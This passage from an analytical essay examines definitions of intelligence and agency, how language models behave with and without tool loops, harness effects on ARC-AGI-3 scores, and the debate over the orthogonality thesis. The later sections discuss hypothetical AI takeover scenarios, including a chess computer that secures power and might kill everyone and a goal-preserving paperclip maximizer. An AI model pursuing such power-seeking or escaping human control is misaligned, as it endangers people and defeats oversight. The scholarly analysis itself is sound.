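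$$V(\pi_{<t})=\sum_{\pi_t\in\Pi}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\,\bigl[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\bigr]$$

Here ρ is the probability that the environment produces version πₜ after the earlier versions, u is the utility of the history so far, and γₜ is the weight of step t. The formula has no separate actions or observations, because both are now changes in the agent.

Suppose a designer has to choose a robot's first program, and only two steps count, each with a weight of 1. A cautious program stays intact and has a utility of 0.6 at each step, for a total of 1.2. A bold program has a utility of 1 at each step, but after the first step there is a 90 per cent chance that the environment overwrites it with a useless one. Its expected total is 1 + 0.1 = 1.1, so the cautious program is better. In Legg and Hutter's framework, the environment can't overwrite the policy.

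The boundary is no longer fixed, but someone still has to choose the utility function u and decide which patterns in the world count as versions of the agent. For a human, Leuenberger uses the state of the brain, in enough detail to include pleasure and suffering. Another difficulty is that ρ stands for the whole universe. According to *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Orseau and Ring admit that "we greatly lack insight into ρ". They also have to limit the length of the first program, because the best one might otherwise be infinitely long.

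MIRI's *New paper* (2014), an announcement from an AI safety research institute, presents work by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on this framework. They think it fits the real world better than the traditional one, but find that an agent reasoning about its own future versions can run into problems of self-reference. In one of their models, a simple approach lets the agent put off an important task forever, presumably because it can always trust a later version to do it.

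The more recent framework in *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) drops the requirement for an external reward as well. It describes an agent as an automaton within the environment, but it still assigns parts of the environment to the automaton's inputs, outputs and internal state. The threshold repair also needs such an assignment, as would almost any other way of measuring what a particular system can do.

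### Definitions of agency that do not mention intelligence

Defining intelligence as an ability of agents isn't circular if one first defines agents without mentioning intelligence. Russell and Norvig's textbook does this by defining an agent as anything one can view as sensing and acting. A thermostat and a chess engine both qualify. A rock has no obvious sensors, but it takes little imagination to view something as acting. Abel and colleagues point out that one could even describe a wall as taking the action of being knocked over by a wrecking ball.

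The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a stricter test, the intentional stance, which means predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. A system counts as an agent if this works well. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) applies the test to a falling stone. Saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola, but Newton's laws do. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "if it is cold, start heating" and the goal "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. For a chess engine, "it wants to win" is far shorter than a description of its code.

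Dennett's test explains agents by comparing them with rational agents, which may look like another circle. Orseau and colleagues avoid it by replacing the comparison with a calculation. They describe a device directly, as a rule that turns inputs into outputs. They describe an agent through a utility function, and assume that it usually takes the best action for that function but sometimes makes mistakes. If devices and agents are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives:

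$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{history})=\frac{M_g}{M_g+M_d}$$

M_g is the probability of the observed outputs if the system is one of the possible agents, and M_d is their probability if it is one of the possible devices. Orseau and colleagues tested this comparison by moving a triangle around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were more than 200 million to 1 that it was a device. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 that it was an agent. They were still nearly 100,000 to 1 that it was an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, though 36 would have been enough. A system can therefore be an agent without being especially good at achieving its goal.

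This definition uses much of the same mathematics as AIXI, including policies, environments and utility functions, and Legg co-wrote it. But it doesn't use universal intelligence, so one could define intelligence as an ability of these agents without circularity. The calculation still assumes "a clearly identified system", so the boundary problem remains.

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) developed the test that the miswired thermostat failed earlier. The test is whether a system would act differently if its actions had different effects. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* calls agency in this sense "functional" because it concerns how a system works, not what it experiences. In one example, a mouse on ice chooses left or right and moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.75. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so choosing right gives the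 mouse a 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70 per cent chance of getting it. If somebody moves the cheese so that it is on the right with probability 0.1, the same choice gives a 30 per cent chance. A mouse that learns of the change will start going left, which shows that the cheese was a reason for its choice.

Kenton and colleagues object that the approach in *Agents and Devices* considers only what a system actually does, so it might count a rock as an agent if the rock happens to be the right size to block a pipe. Their own test excludes the rock because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. A thermostat passes the test only when considered together with its designers, who would have built it differently if turning on the heater cooled the room.

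The two approaches classify game-playing programs differently. AlphaGo's policy network can play Go well without searching ahead. Orseau and colleagues find it very natural to describe the network as wanting to win, even though it only reacts to positions. Kenton and colleagues generally do not count a trained policy as an agent once it has stopped learning, but they do count the training process that produced it. If Legg and Hutter's informal definition used "agent" in this stricter sense, such a network would have no intelligence of its own, however well it played. That would conflict with Legg and Hutter's view that only performance counts.

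MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, criticize the causal test for giving only a yes or no answer and for requiring someone to label the variables by hand. They measure how much better a goal predicts a system's behaviour than chance does. If a mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, its score is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + ln 2, or about 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards it scores ln 2, or about 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A thermostat that always switches correctly between two settings also scores 0.69, and a rock that can do only one thing scores 0. A mouse that always goes away from the cheese scores 0.69 too, because the score measures how strongly behaviour depends on a goal, not how often the system achieves it.

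According to Bruiger, an agent acts on its own behalf and for its own purposes, mainly to maintain itself or its kind. Organisms do this, but none of the three test cases does.

Abel and colleagues doubt that any such test can settle the matter alone. They argue that agency depends on a frame of four choices: where the system's boundary is, what counts as the source of an action, what counts as a meaningful goal, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of setting it to 20 degrees. Behaviour alone can't rule out such goals, since a reward of zero in every situation is consistent with anything a system does. Kenton and colleagues accept a similar point about their own test, because what counts as a decision depends on which variables the modeller includes.

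| What makes something an agent | Rock | Thermostat | Chess engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| One can view it as sensing and acting | Only with some imagination | Yes | Yes |
| Treating it as rational helps predict it | No | Borderline | Yes |
| It is more probably an agent than a device | No, if it is just falling | Borderline | Yes, even without search |
| It would adapt if its actions had other effects | No | Only together with its designers | Yes, if it searches and has the new rules |
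| It acts to maintain itself | No | No | No |
| It meets four conditions relative to a frame | Depends on the frame | Depends on the frame | Depends on the frame |

An answer that depends on a frame can still be useful. A passenger walking through a train has one speed relative to the train and another relative to the ground, and both are exact. But physicists know how to convert one speed into the other, while Abel and colleagues neither define their frames mathematically nor give a rule for choosing between them. They suggest that one might choose the frame that best predicts or explains the system's behaviour. They also leave open whether intelligence requires agency, or the reverse.

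### Circular definitions and circular arguments

Two terms can each be defined using the other and still be understood. A buyer is someone who gets goods from a seller for money, and a seller is someone who gives goods to a buyer for money. Anyone who can recognize a sale can learn both words together. "Agent" and "environment" work the same way in the agent-environment loop, where each is one side of an exchange of signals.

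Bruiger also connects agency and intelligence through a third idea, self-maintenance. An organism is an agent because it acts to maintain itself, and its intelligence is ultimately its ability to do so. Every agent is then an intelligent entity, but the definition isn't circular, because one can observe whether an organism maintains itself without referring to agency or intelligence. Bruiger accepts that this makes all living things intelligent by tautology. He attributes the intelligence of an AI system that isn't an artificial organism to its creators. People who want to compare machines with each other will find this unhelpful.

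The formula for space-time embedded intelligence has V on both sides, but this is also harmless because the V on the right refers to a later time. In the robot example, nothing counts after the second step, so the last V is 0 and the calculation ends. Leuenberger also rewrites the formula as an ordinary expected sum, with V only on the left.

The intentional stance can define an agent without circularity even if it requires an observer who is an agent. Similarly, a zoologist is a mammal, but she can apply her definition of "mammal" to a whale without first classifying herself. The definitions in step 3 are circular because each term is explained only by the other.

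An argument begs the question when its premises assume its conclusion. Suppose someone argues that a system is intelligent, that only goal-directed agents are intelligent, and that the system must therefore be a goal-directed agent. The second premise may be an acceptable, non-circular stipulation. But under that stipulation, nobody can know that the system is intelligent without knowing that it is goal-directed. If the only evidence of its intelligence is that it does well in written exams, the first premise already assumes that it is goal-directed.

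Conversely, a report might include the circular definitions in its glossary but then describe an experiment in which a system changed its plans whenever the effects of its actions changed. The definitions would be useless, but the experiment would still be evidence that the system is an agent. Step 3 of the charge therefore does not support step 5. Whether an argument about risk establishes agency by definition depends on the reasons in that argument, even if someone has defined "agent" badly.

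### Judging the loop by Carnap's criteria

A definition that isn't circular may still be a poor one. Carnap used "explication" to mean replacing a vague everyday concept with a more exact one, as zoologists did with "fish". One can also judge the agent-environment loop by the four criteria Chen borrowed from Carnap.

To make a term exact, Carnap wanted the rules for its use to connect it with other scientific concepts, as physicists connect temperature with the motion of molecules. Circular definitions of "agent" and "intelligence" fail this test because they connect the two terms mainly with each other. Legg and Hutter's informal definition does better, but Chen warns that words like "broad" and "complex" can mean almost anything, and "a wide range of environments" has the same problem. Legg and Hutter's formula solves this problem by specifying the environments exactly, though the choice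 of reference machine and the boundary of the system remain open. Having to specify the boundary isn't unusual, since someone who reports a temperature also has to say what she measured.

Carnap required the new concept to be similar enough to the old one to be usable in most cases where people have used the old one, but he permitted considerable differences. Universal intelligence ranks Kasparov above Deep Blue and can apply to dogs, people and programs. But knowledge that brings no reward, such as the avoider's, doesn't raise an agent's score. Whether excluding such knowledge is justified, as excluding whales from "fish" was, depends on how useful the new concept is to researchers.

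For Carnap, a concept is fruitful if it is useful for stating many general laws or theorems. Universal intelligence has led to theorems, such as Alexander and Hutter's result about dual policies, but it has been much less useful for stating laws about real systems because nobody can calculate the score exactly. Chen treats testability as one sign of fruitfulness, and the C-Test does better by that standard because its makers tried it on people. The formula for universal intelligence is simple in that it fits on one line, but a reader has to understand Kolmogorov complexity first.

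By these criteria, a definition based on the agent-environment loop is a reasonable choice for comparing systems that act, provided that its users first specify what counts as the system and its actions. For comparing systems that only predict, the loop adds unnecessary rewards and actions, and a measure of prediction would be simpler and easier to test.

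## Language models measured with and without an action loop

Language models are a hard case for steps 1 and 2 of the charge because engineers can run the same trained network with or without an agent-environment loop. The network itself only takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The program around it determines what counts as its actions and rewards, and whether its outputs affect what it receives later.

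### One network in three settings

Suppose an engineer tests how well the network predicts each token of an old newspaper article. After "The minister will", the network gives "resign" a probability of 0.3 and "meet" 0.1. The article continues with "meet", so the network receives "meet" next, whatever it predicted. In Legg and Hutter's terms, the network is the policy, each list of probabilities is an action, and the environment is passive. There is no reward unless the engineer adds one, such as a number that rises with the probability given to the correct token.

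Suppose a user asks the network how many days there are from 3 March to 9 May. A program picks a token according to the network's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again, until the answer is complete. The network's outputs therefore become inputs. If it first writes that 28 days remain in March, that April has 30 and that May adds 9, these numbers help it reach 67. Someone who treats each token as an action could call this a loop, but the environment only returns what the network wrote, as a sheet of paper does for a person doing a sum. If the whole answer counts as one action, there is no later observation for it to affect. An examiner can supply a reward by marking the answer, but the network need not receive the mark.

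Finally, the user asks the network to repair a calendar program that shows the wrong dates. The network writes a tool call, a request in a fixed format, to open a file. The surrounding program opens the file, adds its contents to the text and runs the network again. The network then writes a corrected line, and the surrounding program saves it, tests the calendar and adds any error messages to the text. A different correction would have led to different messages. The reward could be 1 if the calendar passes all its tests, but an ordinary user doesn't send a reward, so whoever describes the system has to supply one, as with the thermostat.

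| Setting | Policy | Action | Reward | Do outputs affect later inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed text | The network | Probabilities for the next token | A score for prediction, if someone adds one | No |
| Single question | The network and the rule for picking tokens | A token or the whole answer | A mark, if someone gives one | Only by returning the network's own words |
| Tool loop | The network and much of the program around it | A tool call | Passing the tests, for example | Yes |

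The network is the same in every row and is always an agent in the minimal sense, but the outside world responds to it only in the tool loop. In Legg and Hutter's framework, the network has no score until someone specifies how it is connected. Step 2 fails for a network that only answers questions. People may well call such a network intelligent because its answers are good, without being committed to the claim that it acts for reward.

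### What the two kinds of training reward

The program around a network decides whether there is a loop, but training affects what the network tends to do in one. Developers begin with pretraining, in which the network learns to predict a very large collection of text. Many then add reinforcement learning on tasks with several steps. If θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, x for the text, h for a whole history of actions and results, and R for its total reward, the two kinds of training aim to maximize:

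$$\text{Pretraining:}\quad \sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_1\ldots x_{t-1})$$

$$\text{Reinforcement learning:}\quad \mathbf{E}_{h\sim p_\theta,\,\mu}\,[R(h)]$$

In pretraining, the text x stays the same whatever the network predicts. Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent used its delusion box to feed itself an easily predicted sequence, but a network in pretraining gains nothing from outputs that would make later text easier to predict. In reinforcement learning, θ affects which histories occur, because the network's outputs partly determine what happens next.

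For example, suppose a program has crashed and a log file records why. In the training text, one programmer in five opens the log before changing anything, so an ideal predictor gives "open the log" a probability of 0.2. Repairs work 80 per cent of the time after someone has read the log, and 10 per cent of the time otherwise. A network that acts according to its predictions of what people would do will succeed in 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 24 per cent of cases. Opening the log, like the climb in the slide game, earns no reward by itself, but reinforcement learning makes the network more likely to do it because it makes a successful repair more likely. Once the probability of opening the log reaches 0.9, the success rate is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 73 per cent.

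Agency may also come from pretraining. Much of the pretraining text is about people who want something, and a network that predicts their next step well probably has to represent what they want. In a tool loop, it could then imitate somebody pursuing a goal. Reinforcement learning, on the other hand, may produce only a habit. The network might open every log because doing so was rewarded in training, without representing what logs are for. The causal test of Kenton and colleagues could help distinguish these cases. An experimenter could mention in the prompt that the log belongs to a different program and see whether the network still opens it.

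Training also complicates the use of language models as examples of pure prediction. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the company trains its models to write private reasoning before they reply or call a tool, and that the conversation history keeps this reasoning. Such training prepares a model for an action loop, even if the model later takes an exam without tools. A base model, which has been pretrained but not trained further, is a clearer example of a predictor.

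### Tests without a loop and tests with one

Developers can measure base models without an action loop. According to thezvi's newsletter *AI #197*, OpenAI has published the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested it as a way to follow AI progress. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about each token of a text, and is the text compression measure on a different scale. If a model gives the three correct tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, encoding them takes 1, 2 and 3 bits. The average is 2 bits, so the perplexity is 2² = 4, as if the model had been choosing between four equally likely tokens each time.

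Exams also test language models without an action loop, and the first two versions of the ARC-AGI benchmark, which use pairs of coloured grids, are examples. The *Leaderboard* from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, describes them as measuring "passive fluid intelligence". ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes base models' results on these versions as "single-shot inference" without extended reasoning.

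Other measures depend on an action loop. METR, a research organization that tests AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Length here means the time skilled people need, not the time the model takes. A model that completed 80 per cent of 15-minute tasks, 50 per cent of one-hour tasks and 20 per cent of four-hour tasks would have a one-hour horizon. The model works in a program that executes its commands and returns the results, so a mistake early in a long task can ruin later steps. A model that could only write an answer would fail most of these tasks, even if it knew a lot about software.

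ARC-AGI-3 also needs a loop, and comes close to the situation Legg and Hutter had in mind. It consists of turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to try actions to find out what they do and what the goal is. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists four abilities this requires: exploring, building a model of the environment, setting goals, and planning. But the models don't see their scores. OpenAI explains that an action returns only a text version of the screen and the number of the current level. Reaching a new level is therefore the nearest thing to a reward, and the model has to infer that it is desirable.

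A system's ARC-AGI-3 score depends on how many actions it uses. At the launch in March 2026, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gave the formula for each level as the number of actions by a good first-time human player divided by the system's number, with the result squared. The maximum is 1. A system that needs 100 actions where the human needed 10 therefore gets 1 per cent. Ignoring the extra weight of later levels, a system could score 25 per cent overall by finishing every level with twice as many actions as the human, or by finishing a quarter of the levels with the same number as the human.

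These rules matter when comparing the versions. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-5.6, a model from July 2026, at 97.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, 92.5 on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.78 on ARC-AGI-3. The last percentage measures something different from the others, and the program that connected the model to the games caused part of the low score. The gap is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that a system can be very intelligent as long as it doesn't have to act.

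### What differed between the harnesses

A harness is a program that connects a model to its tasks, executes its actions and decides which text it receives. OpenAI found that the official ARC-AGI-3 harness discarded GPT-5.6's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some short notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old material instead of deleting it, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48 per cent on the same scale.

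ARC Prize replied, according to The Decoder, that its standardized approach leaves out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. By September 2026 it was reporting results from two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for all providers and lets the model choose which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between actions and summarizes long conversations. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored at best 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter.

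| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The gap of 37 points comes mainly from what the system retains between one action and the next. Both harnesses have an action loop, so the gap doesn't show the effect of adding one. Legg and Hutter's framework can't account for part of the gap because it places no limit on computing time. Deleting old moves would still make AIXI perform worse, because it removes information, but AIXI could recover from losing its reasoning by working everything out again before each move. A real network has to redo that reasoning in a limited number of tokens, and often does it worse the second time.

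### Whether the score belongs to the model

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits the result to the model: "Astra also saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score." TNW's headline credits the harness instead: *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. TNW's best evidence is that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning turned off, 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort in the Standard harness.

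The score depends on both the model and the harness, so "not the model" goes too far. GPT-5.6 also kept its reasoning and had its old material summarized in OpenAI's experiment, yet it reached only 38.3 per cent. The comparison is rough because OpenAI used the public games and ARC Prize used the semi-private ones, but a gap of about 60 points between two models with similar memory is hard to attribute to the harness. Since the two act together, it may not be possible to say how much of the score belongs to the model alone.

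Later results support this. In December, Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent with a provider adapter and 70.3 per cent with the Standard harness. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5 and 49.8 per cent respectively. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the best Standard score, 81.2 per cent, while ARC Prize's list of results gives it 97.72, presumably with an adapter. If so, GPT-6.2 ranks ahead of Fable 5.2 with an adapter and behind it with the Standard harness, which means the scores don't depend on the network alone.

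The harness's contribution matters more for judging a result. The Decoder describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6, using a hand-built harness, scored 97.1 per cent on a familiar game and 0 per cent on an unfamiliar one. The harness evidently contained its developers' knowledge of the familiar game. ARC Prize wants to exclude this kind of help because it wants to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the people who prepared it. Letting a model keep its own reasoning is different, because this adds no information about the games beyond what the model has worked out for itself. The human testers also remembered their earlier thoughts.

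ARC Prize reasonably replies that a future AGI should be able to manage with the Standard harness by writing good notes. It treats results from PRO-LONG, a more elaborate harness in which Astra could write and run code, separately. It attributes those results to the model and its tools together, since the human testers had no such tools. Strands Agents, a maker of agent software, reports a score of 99.95 per cent for Claude Opus 5 in its own harness, against an official score of 30.16. The difference between the two scores shows the benefit of the harness only if both come from the same games and nobody adapted the harness to those games.

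For steps 1 and 2, the simplest approach is to attribute the score to the system tested and state that system's boundary. To measure what the network contributes, a researcher can change the network and keep the harness fixed, or do the reverse to measure the harness's contribution.

### Two readings of the separation

On one reading, language models show that intelligence and agency are separate. A base model may predict text extremely well even though its outputs don't affect its inputs. Even a model with more training can answer hard questions when it has nothing to act on. Some models also do well on static puzzles and badly in interactive games. ARC Prize lists Meta's Muse Spark Open, from October 2026, at 89.0 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 0.42 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. The difference in scoring can't explain all of this gap. A system that finished every level would score this low only if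 it took about 15 times as many actions as the human player, and The Decoder reported that ARC Prize planned to stop systems at five times the human number.

On the other reading, all this is true but makes little practical difference. A basic loop needs only a short program that sends the text to the model, executes the tool call, adds the result to the text and repeats. ARC Prize gives entrants in its ARC-AGI-3 contest templates, including one for the open model GPT-OSS-120B. One of the entries it singled out used that template, and its best run was with all of the author's additions switched off. The difference between a predictor and an acting system is not very reassuring if anyone can turn one into the other in an afternoon.

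Early results on ARC-AGI-3 are evidence against part of this argument. In March 2026 every leading model had a loop and scored below 1 per cent. The loop was easy to add, but it gave the models feedback without the skill to use it. By September, better models had closed most of the gap even in the Standard harness. Astra with the Provider Adapter used fewer actions than the median human on 96 per cent of levels, although ARC Prize had expected AI systems to keep needing more actions than people. With the definition of intelligence unchanged, these results make the argument from ease much stronger for the best models of late 2026 than it was for those of the spring.

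Astra also planned its moves, at least within the games, which suggests that it selects actions for their effects. A high score alone could not establish this. In its notes, Astra set out sequences of moves in advance, such as extending one mechanism, retracting another and then shortening the first. In PRO-LONG, it wrote one program to find routes through a maze with guards and another to compare its predictions with what happened.

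This doesn't show that the network has goals outside the games. ARC Prize notes that the games have deterministic mechanics and closed-ended goals. People designed those goals and started each game, and the network works towards the next level only while the harness keeps running it. Incidents with deployed agents are better evidence than puzzle scores of whether such systems pursue aims that nobody gave them.

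## Two meanings of intelligence in the argument for existential risk

Step 5 of the charge, that arguments for AI risk obtain agency by definition, applies only to arguments that depend on what "intelligent" means. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, examine an argument of this kind. They reconstruct it from the writings of Bostrom, Stuart Russell and others, and call it the standard argument that AI could lead to human extinction:

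1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would escape human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

They call premise 1 the singularity claim and introduce it with a passage by I. J. Good, who pointed out in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity. A machine that far surpassed people at every such activity could therefore design better machines than people can, which would set off an "intelligence explosion". Premise 2 is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis without his qualification "more or less".

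Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each, in which case the argument equivocates. It would be like arguing that white suitcases are easy to carry because they are light and light suitcases are easy to carry.

### The definitions behind the premises

For the singularity claim, Müller and Cannon quote Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which defines a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". They call this general intelligence, meaning human intelligence to a greater degree.

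Müller and Cannon quote Bostrom's 2012 paper for the orthogonality thesis. The paper roughly equates intelligence with "the capacity for instrumental reasoning". Instrumental intelligence is skill at finding the means to a given end. Müller and Cannon find the same idea in Legg and Hutter's definition and in Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019). Russell considers an entity more intelligent the more likely its actions are to get it what it wants, given what it has observed.

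These definitions presuppose different degrees of agency. Russell's assumes that the entity wants something. Legg and Hutter's requires an agent that can achieve goals, but the goals need not be its own. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence mentions neither goals nor actions, so a system that only answered questions might satisfy it. His orthogonality thesis is explicitly about agents, since it describes how "possible agents" can vary.

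### Müller and Cannon's dilemma

Müller and Cannon try to repair the argument by using the same meaning of intelligence in both premises. If that meaning is general intelligence, they doubt the orthogonality thesis, because a general intelligence should be able to think about its goals and change them. Somebody brought up to count grains of sand could ask whether this was worth doing and then stop. To rule this out for a superintelligent AI, one would have to claim that it could not reflect on its goals, would not reflect on them, would never revise them, or would revise them but not act on the change. Müller and Cannon find all four claims implausible, because people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the result.

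Müller and Cannon doubt the singularity claim if both premises are about instrumental intelligence. AlphaGo plays Go better than any human but is not a threat to anyone, because it deals only with the game. They contrast it with Steve Omohundro's imaginary chess computer, which realizes that it would win more games with more computing power and a secure supply of electricity. It might conclude that the safest plan is to kill everyone. To reach that conclusion, it has to leave the "frame" of the chessboard, meaning the range of things it treats as relevant. Müller and Cannon ask why a system that can do this wouldn't also ask whether chess matters.

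To illustrate the problem, they imagine an improved AlphaGo that they call AlphaGo+++. Under the standard argument, it can work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent. But it apparently can't work out that some things are more important than winning at Go, or that one should keep promises, other things being equal. They call this line between possible and impossible thoughts arbitrary.

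Someone could defend the line by assuming that no goal is better than any other, so the system has nothing to discover by reflecting. Müller and Cannon reply that those who warn of existential risk have neither stated nor justified this assumption. Another defence is that the system might see that its goals are wrong but lack the motivation to change. Müller and Cannon answer that the argument would then no longer need the orthogonality thesis, and they ask whether a superintelligent AI without any motivation is possible and whether it would be dangerous.

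They conclude that there is not yet a sound argument for existential risk from AI. They still think that capable instrumental AI could do great damage if people designed or used it badly, and they acknowledge that they may have overlooked a better argument.

### Häggström's reply

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Häggström (2021) replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligent AI could reflect on its goals, because otherwise it would lack an ability that people have. He also agrees that it would act on any revised goals, because in AI research a system's goal is what it acts towards. He is unsure how often it would reflect on its final goals, and thinks this may depend on its design.

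His main argument is that it would rarely revise them. Suppose an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It would judge both goals by the number of paperclips, because that is still its standard. Since it would usually make fewer paperclips after switching, it keeps its goal. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, similarly expect an AI to use its intelligence to achieve its goals rather than conclude that they are pointless. AIXI fits this description because its formula contains no step at which it could revise the sum of rewards.

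Häggström does describe a situation in which the paperclip maximizer would change its goal. A more powerful AI captures the maximizer and threatens to destroy it, along with every paperclip the captor finds. The captor offers to build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the maximizer adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. The maximizer compares the two outcomes by its current goal and then rewrites that goal.

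*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) uses cases of this kind to distinguish two versions of the thesis. The strong version holds that in any given environment, more or less any level of intelligence is compatible with more or less any final goal. The weak version holds that for more or less any such pair, there is some environment in which the two are compatible. The examples refute only the strong version. An argument about risk on Earth needs a version between these two, because it depends on whether dangerous goals are compatible with high intelligence in the environment we live in.

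Häggström answers the complaint about AlphaGo+++ by distinguishing two senses in which a thought may be accessible to an AI. In the weak sense, the AI can consider whether the thought is true, and a superintelligent AI can consider anything people can. In the strong sense, the AI can also conclude that the thought is true. More intelligence can make a false thought, such as that the moon is made of green cheese, less accessible in the strong sense.

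Whether the Go-playing AI would conclude that killing all humans has negative utility depends on what "utility" means. If utility is the number of games won, and killing everyone leaves that number unchanged, the utility is zero and the statement is false. If utility is pleasure minus suffering, the AI could accept the statement and carry on with its plan, because its only goal is to win at Go.

The weakest point in Müller and Cannon's case is their interpretation of the orthogonality thesis. When they discussed the paper with readers, they said that on this interpretation an AI cannot consider whether a world with more pleasure is better than one with more pain. But Bostrom's thesis is about which levels of intelligence can be combined with which final goals, and it does not limit what an AI can think about. Dung (2024) makes a related objection in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*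 Some people infer that an AI would have good goals because intelligence and moral reasoning depend on each other, and Dung argues that they misconstrue the claim that intelligence and goals are independent.

### If there are moral facts

Häggström admits that most of his reasoning would fail if three things were true: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and that any such agent acts on them once it knows them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Philosophers dispute each part. Dung also argues that this inference from intelligence to morality rests on a misunderstanding of the implications of moral internalism, the view that links moral judgement to motivation.

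The argument's conclusion concerns a risk, so uncertainty about the Tall Order lowers the risk without removing it. Suppose someone gives the Tall Order a probability of 30 per cent and would otherwise put the risk at 10 per cent. If the Tall Order guaranteed our safety, the risk would be 0.7 × 10 = 7 per cent. But the Tall Order might not guarantee our safety. If morality demanded as much pleasure as possible, a moral AI might replace human brains with something that feels more pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom considers a compromise in which the AI leaves the Milky Way to us and converts almost everything else.

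Häggström also concedes that his defence is partly circular. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors had asked him why the paperclip maximizer could not realize that another goal was worthier and adopt it. Häggström answered that its goal would then have been something like "make paperclips until you find a worthier goal" from the start, rather than simply to maximize paperclips. This answer assumes that a system can have a stable final goal, which is part of the theory he is defending. One could redescribe any change of mind this way, including a person's, so human examples cannot easily settle the dispute.

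### Whether one meaning can make both premises true

Intelligence can be both general, in that it handles many kinds of problems, and instrumental, in that it finds means to an end. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) combines the two by defining general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, and Legg and Hutter's definition also combines them. AlphaGo is a poor example of instrumental intelligence in this wide sense because it handles only one kind of problem, which is also why Deep Blue scores low on Legg and Hutter's measure, Υ.

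Müller and Cannon's example of frame-changing fits this combined meaning. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep reconsidering what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle. But the general gives up the battle to win the war, so she changes an intermediate goal and keeps the more important one. To go beyond instrumental intelligence, she would have to ask whether the war was worth winning. The chess computer in Omohundro's scenario never needs to evaluate whether chess is worth winning.

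The two philosophers told readers who raised similar points that purely instrumental intelligence would be very limited, and that intelligence general enough to pose an existential risk would also bring reflection on goals. They restated the argument so that a single system has to be both out of control and able to have any goal. They also agreed that the argument might not need the claim that superintelligent AI would definitely escape control. When a reader objected that people revise only their intermediate goals, they acknowledged that they had no theory of how goals relate to one another, but added that some goals might have to stay in place for anyone to judge anything. This is close to Häggström's point that an agent needs a standard to compare goals.

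AIXI shows that wide competence and a fixed standard are at least mathematically compatible. It takes every computable environment into account, so it isn't confined to a frame like the chessboard. With enough evidence about philosophers, it could predict what they would say about the worth of its goal, but it would still choose actions by expected reward. Müller and Cannon know that AIXI cannot revise its reward function, and regard it as an example of instrumental intelligence only. This is consistent with Häggström's reply that instrumental intelligence is sufficient.

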